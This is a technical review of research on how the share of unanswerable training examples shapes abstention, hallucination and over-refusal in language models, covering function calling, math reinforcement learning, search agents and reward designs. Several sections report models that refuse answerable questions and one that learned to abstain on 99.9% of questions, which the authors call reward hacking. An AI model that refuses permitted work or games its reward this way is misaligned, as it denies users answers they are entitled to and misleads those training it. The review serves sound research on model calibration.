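Training only on successful function calls can make a model call a function even when none fits. Lin and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned models on xLAM, a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples. To find a better mixture, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on sets of 10,000 examples and varied the fraction with the right function removed. They evaluated the models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model writes correct calls and whether it makes no call when every function is irrelevant.

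As the fraction of undefined examples rose, the model became better at detecting irrelevant functions and worse at calling relevant ones. The overall score was highest at about 10%. Lin and colleagues therefore added 7,500 undefined examples to the original 60,000, so u was 11%. They note that other models and datasets may need a different proportion.

In *Magnet*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied longer conversations. Every training set had the same 20,000 single-turn calls and 8,000 multi-turn conversations, plus 2,000 to 10,000 examples with irrelevant functions (6.7% to 26.3% of the total). The best balance between performance on 200 irrelevance tests and 200 multi-turn tests was at about 15% to 17%. The final training set had 6,200 irrelevance examples out of 34,000, or 18%.

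Yin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two public datasets, with and without irrelevance examples:

| BFCL test | Without irrelevance examples | With irrelevance examples |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no call when no function fits | 39.2% | 83.8% |
| Makes a call when a function fits | 100% | 77.8% |
| Correct single-turn calls (benchmark's own prompts) | 88.9% | 87.4% |
| Multi-turn success | 7.1% | 6.3% |

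The test on which the score dropped from 100% to 77.8% probably has only 18 cases, because almost all the scores that the paper reports for it are multiples of one eighteenth. If so, the drop represents four cases. The much smaller change in correct single-turn calls suggests that the overall loss in performance was modest.

Even a small share of undefined examples can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of their own examples and public tool-use data, and its accuracy on BFCL's own prompts fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. They traced the drop to stock refusals in the public data, such as statements that the assistant has no suitable tool. They then removed 1,751 conversations with such refusals, about 8% of the original set, and limited other examples without a tool call. Training on the cleaned mixture brought accuracy back up to 84.8%. The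 researchers' own test had not revealed the problem, since the model completed 99.4% of its tasks even before the cleaning.

In another run, they replaced 1,500 public examples in the cleaned mixture with refusals of requests for which only similar tools were available. These refusals made up about 7% of the training set, close to the share of stock refusals in the original mixture. The average BFCL score rose slightly, from 68.7 before any fine-tuning to 70.0, and the model detected irrelevant tools as well as it had originally. Since the original mixture had caused a collapse, the content of the refusals and the examples around them must matter a great deal.

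Some datasets also teach abstention without a separate set of refusals. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a 500-million-parameter model that, after training on single calls, correctly made no call in only 15.3% of irrelevance tests. The score rose to 90.7% when multi-turn conversations made up 21% of the training data, and to 95.3% when the training data was all conversations. The conversations presumably include turns that should be answered without a call, but most of a conversation may consist of ordinary calls and answers, so the 21% is not the share of undefined examples.

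### Questions about things that are not in the picture

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can describe objects that are not there. To reduce this, the 2023 training set LRV-Instruction includes negative instructions, such as ones about an object missing from the picture. In the accompanying experiments, a balanced ratio of positive and negative instructions gave a more robust model. This is only loosely comparable to other kinds of abstention, because the right response to a negative instruction is often a correction, such as "there is no dog in the picture", rather than "I don't know".

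*Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests personalized assistants that handle several kinds of media, reports a different optimum. It concludes that a fairly small share of unanswerable examples gives a better trade-off between abstention and recall than a balanced set. As the share increased from zero to about half, correct abstention rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, but recall on answerable questions declined.

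*FINER* (2026) describes preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses to questions about fine details of images. Training on negative questions alone improved the model, but less than training on both positive and negative questions.

### Why the best shares differ

| Sweep | Task | Shares tried | Best share | Measure used to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
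| *FinRAG-12B* | Banking questions with retrieved passages | 10% to 30%, in steps of 2 points | 22% (18% of all examples) | Few unsupported answers without a large loss of recall |
| Lin and colleagues | Function calls | Several, in sets of 10,000 examples | About 10% | Overall BFCL score |
| Yin and colleagues | Function calls, including multi-turn conversations | 6.7%, 9.6%, 12.5%, 15.2%, 17.5%, 20.0%, 26.3% | 15% to 17% | Balance of irrelevance detection and multi-turn success |
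| LRV-Instruction | Instructions about images | Several ratios | About 50% | Robustness to positive and negative instructions |
| *Omni-Persona* | Personalized questions in several media | 0% to about 50% | Well below 50%, no single value | Balance of recall and correct abstention |

Part of the variation in the best u comes from how performance is measured. If all errors count equally and only the base rate matters, the best u is the share of undefined inputs in the test. Most BFCL categories require a call, which favors the low share that Lin and colleagues chose. Yin and colleagues used equal numbers of irrelevance and multi-turn tests, so their best u should be about 50% by the same reasoning, but they found that it was much lower.

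One possible reason is that errors accumulate over a conversation. A model that wrongly declines on 5% of turns has only a 77% chance of completing five turns without a needless refusal, so even a small increase in caution can considerably reduce multi-turn success.

The shares are also calculated differently. Yin and colleagues' percentages include only single-turn irrelevance examples, but some of their multi-turn conversations also lack a function or a necessary detail at some turns, and the model should ask about it. The fraction of examples that teach the model to refrain from calling a function is therefore higher than 15% to 17%.

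Lin and colleagues replaced ordinary calls with irrelevance examples, while Yin and colleagues added irrelevance examples without removing any other examples. A high share of irrelevance examples would do less harm when the other examples are kept, which may be one reason Yin and colleagues found a higher optimal share.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's prior behavior. Yin and colleagues' final training set raised irrelevance detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 44.6% to 82.6%, but lowered it in Mixtral-8x7B from 75.4% to 66.5%. When a function did fit, Mixtral made a call in only 39% of cases before fine-tuning and 94% afterward. Much of its initial success at abstaining therefore probably came from a general tendency not to call functions.

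The exact best share of unanswerable examples is also uncertain. With 200 test cases and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so Yin and colleagues' test could not reliably distinguish the effect of a 15% share from that of a 20% share. Some experiments also did not test large enough shares to rule out a high optimum. Yin and colleagues stopped at 26.3%, and an experiment with search agents trained by reinforcement learning stopped at 30%.

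A mixture that works for one task can also cause over-refusal on another. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to combine retrieved text with their own knowledge, tested two Trust-Align models, which their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the 7-billion-parameter one. But the models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and their answer accuracy fell by more than half. Their training may have taught them to abstain whenever the documents were insufficient, even when they could have completed the answer from memory.

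## Unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement fine-tuning can reward abstention only when the model abstains in its own samples. With the same share u of undefined examples, one run can therefore produce a model that almost never abstains, and another a model that abstains on most questions.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns w, and an abstention earns the refusal reward r. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, answering earns p + (1 − p)w on average. Abstaining earns more when

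p < (r − w) / (1 − w)

| Wrong answer (w) | Abstention (r) | Abstaining pays when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% (never) |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | −0.25 | 37.5% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.3 | 65% |

The first row is ordinary accuracy grading, under which a guess never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff on exams for the same reason. They think a few extra hallucination tests cannot change this incentive, so they want to change how existing benchmarks are scored.

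Their argument is about how developers evaluate models, but reinforcement learning often applies the same rule. If every training question has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, abstaining never earns more than answering wrongly. The reward then does nothing to preserve abstention, and the model may stop abstaining on undefined inputs as well.

### Abstention after reasoning training

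Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on math and science questions, where such models usually improve most.

Both reasoning models learned by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by stronger models, so this comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. A comparison of Tülu 3 models comes closer, because this open series has a published version from each stage of training. Abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training for most kinds of question, then declined after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For questions that lacked necessary context, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training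 data contained few such questions.

Raising the reasoning limit of one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy but did not improve abstention, and on one set of math problems abstention got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

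The models in these tests, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard tests factual recall, so newer models' scores on it do not show whether those models still have this problem.

### Five shares of unanswerable math problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much reinforcement learning reduced abstention and tried to reverse the drop by raising u, the share of undefined examples in training. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of math word problems. After training on answerable problems only, it abstained on 8%.

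To make undefined examples, they used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them in one of five ways:

| Change | Example from the instructions to o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Delete a necessary condition | A sponsored race no longer has a stated length |
| Make a condition vague | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
| Add an impossible condition | A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes |
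| Ask about something unrelated | Three people share marbles, and the question asks about a fourth |
| Delete the question | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" becomes "How?" |

o3-mini could also decline to change a problem if no plausible change was available. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged about 87% of its changes successful. Some of the others may have left the problem solvable, and rewarding refusal on those would teach the model being trained to refuse problems that have an answer.

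In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version does not give the starting number, so several answers are possible. The erased number is 7 if the list runs from 1 to 69, but 37 if it runs from 27 to 44. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with some unanswerable problems noted that there were many possibilities and replied "I don't know".

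Shi and colleagues trained four models for 200 steps each and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The total number of problems stayed the same, so more unanswerable problems meant fewer answerable ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

The table gives approximate results for the three Qwen models, based on Shi and colleagues' description of the training curves. Abstention is averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions, and accuracy over five sets of answerable ones.

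| Model | Abstention at u = 0% and 1% | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Below 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 55% at u = 0%, 45% at u = 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | 50–53% at every u |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% | About 49% at u = 1% to 30%, 43% at u = 50% |

The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 98% abstention at u = 50%, while its accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. Its abstention rate at u = 0% is uncertain because the description of the curves gives 20% to 25%, while the main table of results gives 1% or less on all three tests.

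Making 10% of the training examples undefined was enough for three of the four models. In the main table, this share reduced average accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points in all four. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention on SelfAware, a set of factual questions, from 1% to 94%, although all the undefined training examples were math problems.

Every training and test prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The models trained at u = 0% kept answering despite this instruction. The experiment does not show how often the other models would abstain without it.

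The accuracy figures also don't measure how often the models refused answerable problems. If a model refuses a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, its accuracy stays the same, so the over-refusal rate could be much higher than the fall in accuracy.

### How many undefined queries justify the cost

Shi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when a higher u is worthwhile, although they do not make this calculation. Suppose that every response counts as either right or wrong and that all mistakes are equally costly. For Qwen2.5-7B, going from u = 0% to u = 50% loses 10 points of accuracy on defined queries and gains about 75 points of abstention on undefined ones. The gain outweighs the loss when undefined queries make up more than

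0.10 / (0.10 + 0.75) ≈ 12%

of all queries. With 880 defined and 120 undefined queries, the model trained at u = 0% would respond correctly to about 508 and the model trained at u = 50% to about 510. If only 50 of the 1,000 queries were undefined, the first model would be ahead by about 57.

The 10% mixture becomes useful at a much lower share of undefined queries. According to the main table, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by about 3 points and raised abstention by about 82 points, so the gain offsets the loss when only 3% of queries are undefined. The 50% mixture would do better than the 10% mixture only if more than about a quarter of queries were undefined. Both thresholds are lower if an invented answer does more harm than a needless refusal.

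### When refusing everything pays

A separate calculation, which also goes beyond the paper, shows how this reward rule changes the effect of u. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given what the model can tell from its text. Let p be the model's chance of solving the question if it is answerable. Refusing earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)p, so refusing pays when

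q / (1 − q) > p

The left side is the odds, from Bayes' rule, that the question is flawed. A simple classifier compares these odds with 1, but here they only have to exceed p. At u = 10%, evidence that favors a flaw by 5 to 1 gives odds of 0.56. Refusing then has the higher expected reward if the model would solve an answerable version half the time, but not if it would solve it 90% of the time. The rule therefore encourages refusing difficult questions even when there is little evidence that they are flawed.

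If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of question at all, q is simply u. With an average accuracy of a on answerable questions, refusing everything earns more than answering everything when

u > a / (1 + a)

| Current accuracy on answerable questions | Refusing everything pays when u exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 43% |
| 90% | 47% |

The relevant accuracy is the model's current accuracy, which is usually lowest at the start of training. A mixture that would be safe for the finished model could therefore push the model toward refusing everything early in training, and it would then produce no more answers to learn from.

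A model that learns to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions can earn more reward than one that always refuses or always answers. When half the training questions are unanswerable (u = 50%), refusing everything earns an average reward of 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B would earn about 0.7 at that share if it abstained and answered correctly about as often on the training problems as it did on the tests.

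The formula may also help explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed so little until u reached 30%. While a model still refuses at random, refusals receive less reward than answers if u is low, so training tends to remove them before the model learns when to refuse. At a higher u, refusals receive about as much reward as answers and can persist long enough for the model to learn this.

### Refusals too rare to reinforce

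Many recent reinforcement learning projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the reward doesn't change the model.

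If a model refuses an unanswerable question 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has only a 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% chance of containing a refusal. In the other 92% of groups, every response is a wrong answer, so the model learns nothing about abstaining. Doubling the group to 16 raises the chance of at least one refusal to 15%.

When a refusal does appear, however, it has a strong effect. If one refusal earns a reward of 1 and seven answers earn 0, the refusal has an advantage of +2.6 and each answer has an advantage of −0.4. A few early refusals can therefore make later ones more common, which helps explain why abstention often changes abruptly instead of rising steadily with u.

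Shi and colleagues used a different algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with one response per question and 1,024 questions per step. At u = 1%, each step had about ten unanswerable questions. A model that refused 1% of these questions would produce about 20 rewarded refusals in the whole run, compared with about 200 at u = 10%.

### A search agent with two starting points

The model's starting point can matter more than u. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent that looks up Wikipedia passages over several turns, then either answers or replies "not enough information". They tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from more than one passage.

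They compared three ways of using undefined examples:

- In supervised fine-tuning, they made 0% to 30% of the examples refusals written by GPT-oss-120b, a larger open model.
- In reinforcement learning from scratch, they mixed 0% to 30% unanswerable questions into the training set.
- In reinforcement learning after a "cold start", they used the same mixtures but first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by GPT-oss-120b.

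| Training | u | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Supervised only | 10% | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| Supervised only | 20% | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| Supervised only | 30% | 50.5% | 10.7% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement from scratch | 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| Reinforcement from scratch | 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement from scratch | 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
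| Reinforcement from scratch | 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement after cold start | 0% | 54.4% | 0.2% | 45.4% |
| Reinforcement after cold start | 10% | 54.5% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Reinforcement after cold start | 20% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement after cold start | 30% | 55.7% | 1.8% | 42.5% |

At u = 30%, the model trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while the one with a cold start abstained on 1.8%. All the test questions have reference answers, so these figures don't measure hallucination on undefined inputs. An abstention may still be appropriate if the search failed to find the evidence needed.

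For example, an agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained to abstain was asked for the length of the highways in a city, which it identified as Nanjing. The number was missing from the Wikipedia passage, leaving the phrase "there are of highways". The agent considered guessing 338 kilometers, then replied that it did not have enough information.

Both earlier calculations fit the difference between the two starting points. At u = 30%, refusing every question earns more reward than answering every question if accuracy is below 43%. A model that has not yet learned to search may well start below that level, but the supervised model had 53% accuracy before reinforcement learning. It had also imitated only successful searches, so it probably produced very few refusals for the reward to strengthen.

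The results on individual tests show the same pattern. With no unanswerable questions in training, the model trained from scratch correctly answered 27% of MuSiQue questions and 52% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. At u = 30%, it abstained on 75% of MuSiQue questions and 45% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. The reward rule predicts more abstention on harder questions, but it does not predict as much abstention as the model showed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the easier set.

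In supervised fine-tuning, raising the share of refusals from 10% to 30% barely changed the abstention rate. The model may have learned to refuse only after a failed search, which would be strong enough evidence of an unanswerable question to make the base rate unimportant.

### Fixed and adaptive refusal rewards

Developers can also reward abstention without adding undefined examples. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. In theory, setting that amount to 0.05 makes the model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but when they trained from scratch, it abstained on 99.9% of the test questions.

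They describe this as reward hacking, since refusing is much easier than searching. GRPO's scaling probably contributes. In a group of 16 with one refusal and 15 wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is +3.9 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. A model that usually fails is therefore pushed strongly to refuse even when the refusal reward is tiny. After a cold start, when correct answers were more common, fixed rewards produced a more gradual tradeoff between errors and refusals.

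Zhang and colleagues' alternative adjusts the refusal reward for each question. They first estimate p, the probability that a version of the model trained without abstention answers the question correctly. They raise any estimate below 5% to 5%, then set the base reward to

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. A question with p = 30% has a refusal reward of 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2. Since answering earns p on average, abstaining pays below a confidence of 50% in the first case and about 25% in the second.

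A second adjustment compares the fraction of refusals in a training batch with the average base reward, which serves as the expected refusal rate. The refusal reward moves toward −1 when the model refuses too often and toward 1 when it refuses too rarely. If the expected rate is 25% and the model refuses 50% of the time, the refusal reward for the question above falls from 0.21 to −0.19, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. The method averages the difference between the actual and expected rates over time and rounds it, so that random variation doesn't change the reward at every step.

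| Starting point | Refusal reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | Fixed, 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Cold start | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Cold start | Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Cold start | Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| Cold start | Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
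| Cold start | Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

The adaptive reward prevented the collapse in training from scratch. After a cold start, the adaptive reward with γ = 0.2 gave about as many wrong answers as a fixed reward of 0.2, and its share of correct answers was 4 points higher. At the more cautious settings, its advantage over fixed rewards was only about a point. The method requires an extra run over the training questions to estimate p, and Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on one 7-billion-parameter model.

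### Penalizing wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model an incentive to abstain even if abstaining earns no reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

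| Refusal reward | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 4B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The break-even rule explains much of this pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a refusal reward of −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing. Neither model abstained at that setting.

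The models' different reactions to higher refusal rewards also make sense given their accuracy before training. A model with accuracy a earns an average of 2a − 1 per question if it answers everything. Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions without the extra option, so answering everything would earn it −0.06, which is worse than refusing everything even at a refusal reward of 0. Qwen was right on 67.5%, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, which is still better than refusing everything at a refusal reward of 0.3. A refusal reward that makes one model selective can therefore make a less accurate model refuse everything.

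On MATH, a set of open-ended problems, it was hard to get the model to abstain at all. Granite initially abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt allowed it. With eight samples per problem, about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and never abstained.

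To make refusals more common, Jha and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the examples. After reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.5, the model was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 39%. They emphasize that this halved the wrong answers compared with the original model. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, the share of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower and the share of correct answers was 31 points lower. The average reward would be about −0.11, compared with 0.32 for reinforcement learning alone, where the model never abstained.

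They also tried R-Tuning as the first stage instead of random labels. This did worse on MATH, with 21.3% correct, 33.7% wrong and 44.4% abstentions. Jha and colleagues suspect the cause was the number of abstentions after the supervised stage, about 60% of responses compared with about 30% for random labels. They suggest limiting abstentions in that stage to about 20% to 30% for R-Tuning and 10% to 20% for random labels, but did not test these limits. Their test sets had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points in any of their results could be due to chance.

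### Penalizing needless refusals

A penalty can also discourage refusals of answerable questions. Zhai, Liang and Kang used one in *Abstain-R1* when training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain and then explain what information is missing. One of their problems gives a positive number x that satisfies cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y. The model should abstain and point out that the problem never defines y. Asking whether x has a unique value would also be an abstention, but with the wrong explanation.

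They began with supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples from the AbstentionBench datasets. They then used GRPO on Shi and colleagues' math problems, with about 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
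| Unanswerable | Answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong or missing explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right explanation | 1 |

If c is the probability that the explanation is right, refusing pays when

q / (1 − q) > (1 + p) / (0.3 + 0.7c)

For a question with p = 50% and c = 80%, the model should refuse only if the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 64%. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, the threshold would be 33%. The penalty therefore partly offsets how much the unanswerable examples push the model toward refusal.

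Zhai and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Most of their test's about 2,900 questions come from the same datasets as the supervised examples.

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Over-refusal rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 90.6% |
| No unanswerable examples | 67.5% | 0.5% | 95.6% |
| No reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 48.1% |
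| No supervised stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 34.9% |
| Full training, no penalty for needless refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.6% |
| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 36.1% |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 31.9% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But training without unanswerable examples raised it to 67.5%. Including unanswerable examples therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points and raised over-refusal from almost nothing to 20%, but it also reduced the hallucination rate by 64 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, including them is worthwhile when more than about 14% of queries are undefined, which is close to the 12% threshold for Qwen2.5-7B at u = 50%.

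The supervised stage mattered most for the explanations. Without it, the model abstained and gave the right explanation on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% after full training.

Much of the abstention did not require training. When Zhai and colleagues put five solved examples in the original model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, the hallucination rate fell from 90.6% to 40.8%, while the over-refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 23.2%. A fair test of a training mixture should therefore compare the trained model with a well-prompted version of the original.

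### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, train a model to abstain without using undefined labels. The model answers every question and adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. They sample ten responses and group those with the same meaning. The model earns a reward for "sure" if at least five responses agree with its answer, and for "unsure" if fewer do. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

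The model always answers, so it does not have to discover that it can refuse. A developer does not choose u, because the number of responses that should say "unsure" depends on how consistently the model answers. When the samples disagree, two responses to the same question can have different targets.

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one set of factual questions and compared it with a version trained with R-Tuning. The R-Tuning version was better at abstaining on the kind of question used in training. On TriviaQA, which neither version was trained on, An and Xu's version was better at both answering and abstaining. Its accuracy there was 61.7%, compared with 26.3% for R-Tuning and 68.4% for the original model.

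The method works less well on common misconceptions. If a model gives the same wrong answer in most of its samples, it earns the confidence reward for saying "sure". The separate correctness reward can counter this only if a correct answer appears among the ten samples.

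## Which undefined examples carry over to new kinds of input

Two training sets with the same undefined share u can lead to very different behavior on a new kind of undefined input. The examples determine which features the model learns to treat as signs to abstain, and the new input may lack them. Training on unanswerable math problems led one model to abstain on factual questions, but transfer can also fail between questions with identical wording.

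### Outliers in image classification

An image classifier that knows ten classes assigns one of them even to a picture that belongs to none, often with high confidence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed fine-tuning the classifier on a second dataset of pictures from outside its classes. On these outliers, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes. The training loss is

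average loss on ordinary examples + λ × average cross-entropy from the uniform distribution on outliers

where λ is 0.5 for images and 1 for text. At test time, a low top probability marks an input as an outlier. The test outliers came from datasets that the network had not seen in training.

The table gives the share of ordinary inputs that each classifier wrongly flagged when its threshold caught 95% of the test outliers. In abstention terms, this is the over-refusal rate at a hallucination rate of 5%.

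| Classifier | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Objects, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. The house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers and became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs. But when the outliers were made by adding noise to images, the network memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images from a generative network also worked poorly. In a separate experiment, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with them wrongly flagged 37.3% of ordinary images, compared with 32.3% without any outliers and 11.8% with real ones.

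The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly improved the CIFAR-100 classifier, whereas 50,000 varied images from the web worked almost as well as a much larger sample. In another test, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average precision at detecting new outliers was 78.5% after training on outliers from 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The sets with more classes probably also had more images, so the first comparison is better evidence for variety.

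The outliers also had to be close enough to the ordinary data. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outliers to look more like the ordinary text. Without this step, the network could separate the two by an easy cue that new outliers might not share. Giving difficult outliers more weight helped with the hardest test cases but made the network slightly worse at detecting simple noise.

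The researchers also tried a separate "reject" class, which is closer to training a language model to write "I don't know". This worked less well than spreading the probability over the known classes. The lessons about variety and easy cues should still apply to abstention, though the gains may differ in size.

### Hallucinations that resemble recall

Undefined questions can look alike and still differ inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* studied sentences for Llama-3-8B to complete, such as one that begins "The name of the father of" and continues with a person's name. It divides the wrong completions into two kinds:

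- In an **unassociated hallucination**, the model makes little use of the name. It might say that Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing, was born in Portland.
- In an **associated hallucination**, the model uses a real association that does not answer the question. It might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that its pretraining text often mentions with him.

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

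They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions from one group of errors, with refusals as the targets, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, with its original answers as the targets. This made the undefined share 50% in both runs. Each test group had 200 questions.

| Errors with refusals in training | Unassociated test questions refused | Associated test questions refused |
|---|---|---|
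| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The first model also refused 29.5% of the test questions that the original model had answered correctly. It refused associated hallucinations at about the same rate, 28%, so it had not learned to distinguish them from facts.

The paper's explanation is based on the model's internal state just before it answers. When the model makes little use of the name, this state mostly reflects the wording that all the questions share, so the states for unassociated hallucinations are close together. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5. It was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, because information about each person had moved the states in different directions. Fine-tuning can teach the model to refuse when its state falls in a compact cluster, but the states for associated hallucinations are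 scattered among those for correct answers.

Two further measurements support this account. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are better separated, was 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, but 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers. A detector based on internal states caught 90% of unassociated hallucinations while wrongly flagging 17% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 70% while wrongly flagging 42% of correct answers. Because associated hallucinations are so hard to tell apart from correct answers, raising u would mostly make the model refuse more often both when it would have been wrong and when it would have been right.

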